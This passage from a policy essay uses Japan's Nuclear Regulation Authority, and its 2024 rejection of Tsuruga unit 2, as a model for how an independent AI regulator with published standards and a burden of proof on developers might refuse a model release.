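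The refusal concerned unit 2 of the Tsuruga plant. The new standards forbid operators to put important safety equipment above a fault that could move, which in practice means one that has moved within about the last 120,000 years. Experts working for the Authority warned in 2013 that a fault under the reactor was probably active. The owner, Japan Atomic Power, disagreed and applied for a review in 2015. Its documents contained more than a thousand errors, and in 2020 the Authority found that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples without saying so. The Authority suspended the review, later resumed it, and rejected the application in November 2024.

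The Authority found that the company could not rule out that an active fault ran beneath the reactor. Because the rules put the burden of proof on the company, the Authority could say no without proving that the fault was active. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had no such rules to rely on when he restricted Fable 5.

The Authority has acted against working reactors too. In 2019 it refused to extend a deadline for building emergency control facilities for use in a terrorist attack, so Kyushu Electric had to shut down both reactors at its Sendai plant in 2020. It also barred TEPCO from moving fuel at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant for more than two years because of poor security, although two reactors there had already passed their safety review.

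We cannot credit all of this to the new design. The disaster changed public opinion, local governors could hold up restarts, and courts stopped some reactors that the Authority had approved. Companies closed many reactors because expensive upgrades made little sense for old, small units. Critics of nuclear power object that the Authority does not review evacuation plans, while the industry complains that reviews which should take two years take ten. But the commissioners, not a governor or a court, made the Tsuruga decision, applying their own standard despite the company's strong opposition.

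The regulator's independence has since come under pressure. In 2023 parliament took the limit on reactors' operating lives out of the nuclear safety law and put it in one that the economy ministry administers, so that time a reactor spends shut down need not count toward the limit. This gave the promoters of nuclear power back one of the decisions they had lost, after about ten years of statutory protection. The commissioners accepted the plan by four votes to one, though they usually decide unanimously.

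Japan's experience with nuclear regulation suggests that an AI regulator will seldom refuse a product while it works for the ministry that promotes the industry, even if it has hundreds of staff. Moving the regulator out of that ministry, giving it published standards and putting the burden of proof on the company can change that without many new people. Several arrangements for regulating AI resemble Japan's before 2012. South Korea's science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act and is also investing in its own frontier model. In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary the power to block a release.

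The comparison fails when the AI developer is foreign. Such a developer can launch its model in another country, whereas Japan Atomic Power could not move its reactor and had nothing to sell while it stood idle. Only the United States, and China for its own companies, can now refuse an AI model in anything like the way Japan refused Tsuruga 2. Even they would need a standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to run, comparable to Japan's geological standard for reactors, and none exists yet.
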